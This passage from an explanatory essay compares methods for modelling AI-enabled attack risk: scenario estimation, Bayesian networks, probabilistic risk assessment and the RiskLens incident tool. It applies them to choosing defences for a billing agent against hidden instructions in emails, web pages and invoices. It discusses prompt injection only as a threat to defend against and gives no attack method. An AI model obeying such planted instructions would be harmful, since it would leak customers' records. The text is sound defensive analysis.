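A developer assessing a new model has to consider many attackers, targets and steps at once. Jackson and colleagues compared the main methods for doing this after a workshop with 22 experts. Several of them had helped develop the methods, so they have a stake in the comparison.

Scenario-based risk estimation comes from Malcolm Murray and others at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk. Analysts choose representative scenarios and break each into the number of attempts, the chance of getting through each step, and the damage. They use past incidents to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how much a model with certain test scores would change each number. An invented example for one kind of data theft might look like this:

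| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per year | 500 | 750 |
| Attacker gets into the network | 50% | 50% |
| Attacker finds valuable data | 40% | 40% |
| Attacker gets the data out | 20% | 30% |
| Successful thefts per year | 20 | 45 |
| Damage at $500,000 each | $10 million | $22.5 million |

AI adds $12.5 million a year in this example. A defence that brought the success rate of the last step back to 20 per cent would prevent 15 of the 45 thefts and save $7.5 million. The real method uses ranges instead of single numbers, and a computer samples from them repeatedly to estimate a range for the yearly damage. A companion study of cyberattacks found that AI increased the risk across attack types, but for different reasons. For some types, it made attackers more capable, while for others it let them attempt more attacks or let less skilled people take part.

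Another method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts affect the probability of others. Krystal Jackson and others proposed using one to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold at which a developer might have to pause a release or submit to an audit. They would use incident data mainly as evidence to update that probability.

Suppose, again using invented figures, that a developer starts with a 20 per cent probability that its model gives novice hackers substantial help. The model then passes a hacking test that 80 per cent of helpful models and 30 per cent of unhelpful ones would pass. The probability rises to (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 40 per cent. Later, investigators report a serious break-in by a novice who used the model. If such a report is three times as likely when the model gives substantial help as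 when it doesn't, the probability rises to 67 per cent. A developer that had set its threshold for action at 50 per cent would now have to act. Neither the test nor the report would have been enough alone, because the test raises the probability only to 40 per cent and the report only to 43 per cent.

A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so it has trouble representing an attacker and a defender who respond to each other. The number of probabilities someone has to supply also grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for a yes-or-no fact that depends on ten others.

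Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted PRA to AI so that it relies much less on past failures. Assessors work systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible harms forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, then place each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions. Incidents could help them spot a harm they had missed or a band that looks too low, but the method doesn't need a failure rate to start from. It therefore suits new harms better than SaferAI's method, though two harms in the same band may still differ a good deal in size.

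### What remains unvalidated

Analysts can test a model of flood damage against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues say that nobody can yet do this for catastrophic AI risks, because the catastrophes haven't happened and the near misses are poorly documented. Even for cyberattacks, sources differ so much about the damage that it is hard to check whether a model would have predicted past losses.

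The starting values are also getting harder to estimate. Incident reports often don't record whether the attacker used AI, and as more attackers use it, there will be fewer attacks without AI to compare with. Developers may have to run trials with and without AI to find out how much it helps attackers.

Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent. But an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too, so the chances of success at different steps of an attack are likely to rise together. Rasmussen's team looked for similar shared causes in reactors. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating every relationship could add more uncertainty than it removes.

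The list of scenarios is also incomplete, so the total is probably an underestimate. That matters less for comparing two safeguards than for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest using several models built on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of yearly damage but all rank the same safeguard first, a developer has reasonable grounds for buying it. The agreement is weaker evidence if the same experts supplied the numbers for every model.

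### Learning from other companies' incidents

A small company can't build models like these, and its own log may contain very few attacks, but it can still look at what happened to similar products. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that takes a description of an AI product and finds past incidents similar to ones that might happen to it. The system draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies.

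RiskLens compares products and incidents on eight features, including the technology, the users and the setting, and also on the wording of their descriptions. It then shows the five most relevant incidents, with possible scenarios and remedies. For an email marketing tool, it found a case where researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. For the same tool, a simpler system that compared only the wording suggested an incident where Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge.

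An AI model, GPT-4o, judged which of the two systems' suggestions were more relevant:

| Version of RiskLens | Comparisons | RiskLens preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 246 | 86.2% |
| Original, on products from the next 20 months | 150 | 85.3% |
| With 13 features added after a user study | 245 | 91.4% |

GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings for training RiskLens, which gave RiskLens an advantage when GPT-4o judged the pairs. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because Tang and colleagues changed the judging criteria as well as the features.

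In the user study, 21 people with experience of AI rated their plans for assessing risk more highly after using RiskLens, but the study had no control group. Nobody has tested whether companies that use RiskLens suffer less harm. It can help a company think of a danger, but not work out how often that danger occurs, and it will miss any attack that nobody has reported yet.

### What a small company can do without a model

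The company with the billing agent can combine the two approaches in an afternoon or two, apart from the testing:

1. List the ways the agent could cause harm, using its own log, other companies' incidents and every route by which outside material reaches the agent.
2. Record failed attacks as well as successful ones, with the route and the amount of use. If few people have tried to attack the agent, the rule of three shows how little a clean record proves.
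3. Have people attack the agent with each barrier in place, and let them change their methods when they fail.
4. Work out the losses twice, once assuming that attackers carry on as before and once assuming that they move to the weakest route. If the same barrier wins both times, buy it. If not, find the switch point.
5. Check the log after buying the barrier to see whether attackers have changed route.

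The company should also look for defences that work whatever the attacker does. For example, ordinary code could stop the agent from sending a customer's records to any address except the one on that customer's account. This would work whether the hidden instructions came in an email, a web page or an invoice.

The company can now rank billing errors and attacks on the same list, by savings per dollar spent. The bill checker from the earlier example costs $40,000 a year and saves $54,000, or $1.35 per dollar. The general barrier costs $100,000 and saves $32,000 per attempt if attackers switch and each success costs $200,000. That is $1.28 per dollar at four attempts a year and $1.60 at five, so the checker comes first if the company expects four attempts and the barrier comes first if it expects five. If one theft could bankrupt the company, it might reasonably put the barrier first even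 when it expects four.

A more elaborate model would probably not be worth its price. If the company buys the general barrier and attackers don't switch, its choice costs $3,400 more per attempt than the email barrier would have. If it buys the email barrier and attackers do switch, its choice costs $2,000 more per attempt than the general barrier would have. At five attempts a year, even a perfect prediction of how attackers would respond could save at most $17,000 a year.

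### When a large developer needs a model

For a developer whose customers face 10,000 such attempts a year, the same mistakes would cost $34 million or $20 million. A team of analysts would be cheap by comparison if it had a reasonable chance of preventing the mistake.

Developers have reasons besides scale to build a model. Without one, a developer with dozens of scenarios and safeguards can't easily see that one safeguard protects against six attacks while another duplicates it. Developers also have to prevent a harm such as a pandemic before they have any incident data on it. And they may have to justify their decisions to people outside the company, who can dispute a model's written assumptions more easily than a manager's hunch.

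European rules support the same conclusion. The Code of Practice for the EU AI Act asks developers of the most powerful AI models to use "state of the art" methods to model and estimate systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts haven't agreed on what they are. A developer could therefore comply with a rather weak risk model unless outsiders can examine it.

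Workshop participants generally thought that developers should update their risk models on fixed dates and also when the evidence changes, for example after a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI model.

### Objections

Critics can fairly say that these methods replace one invented probability with a dozen. The air-marshal example needs guesses about what terrorists value, how likely they think they are to succeed, and what they think the government believes. Breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones helps only if people are better at making the smaller ones. If the analysts misunderstand what the attacker wants, that error may affect all the smaller judgements, and simulating 10,000 random draws won't remove it.

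Switch points are a partial answer. A rough guess is good enough if it is far from the point where the decision changes, but if plausible guesses fall on both sides of that point, the analyst should say so. The defender can then make a robust decision, as Brown and Cox recommended, or spend the money on limiting the damage from any attack.

Another objection is that collecting experts' judgements properly takes time and a skilled organiser, and few people understand both AI and a field such as virology. Some researchers have tried using language models as simulated experts, which cost little to run. Some of the models' estimates have closely tracked those of human experts. But two sets of estimates can correlate closely while both are far too high, and nobody has shown that the simulated experts' figures are accurate. It is also circular to use AI models to judge how dangerous AI models are,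 particularly if a model can infer the estimate's purpose.

A more basic problem is that almost any evidence can be made to fit a threat model. If no attack comes, the model's author can say the defence deterred attackers, and if attackers use another route, the author can say it diverted them. The author can avoid this by writing down in advance what would count against the model. Suppose the company's engineers predict that, with only the email barrier in place, more than two-thirds of attempts would come by web page. If the company therefore buys the general barrier instead, it can't test the prediction. If it bought the email barrier first and four of the next five attempts still came by email, the engineers would have good reason to drop the prediction, since that result had less than a 5 per cent chance if they were right.

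Developers can test some steps of a catastrophic attack. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of trials that measure how much AI helps people with a particular task. For example, Hong and colleagues' biology trial would have been a reason to recheck a risk model that assumed mid-2025 AI models would double novices' success rate. These trials can't test a risk model's estimate of how many people want to start a pandemic, so developers should check whether their choice of safeguards would change if that estimate were ten times higher or lower.
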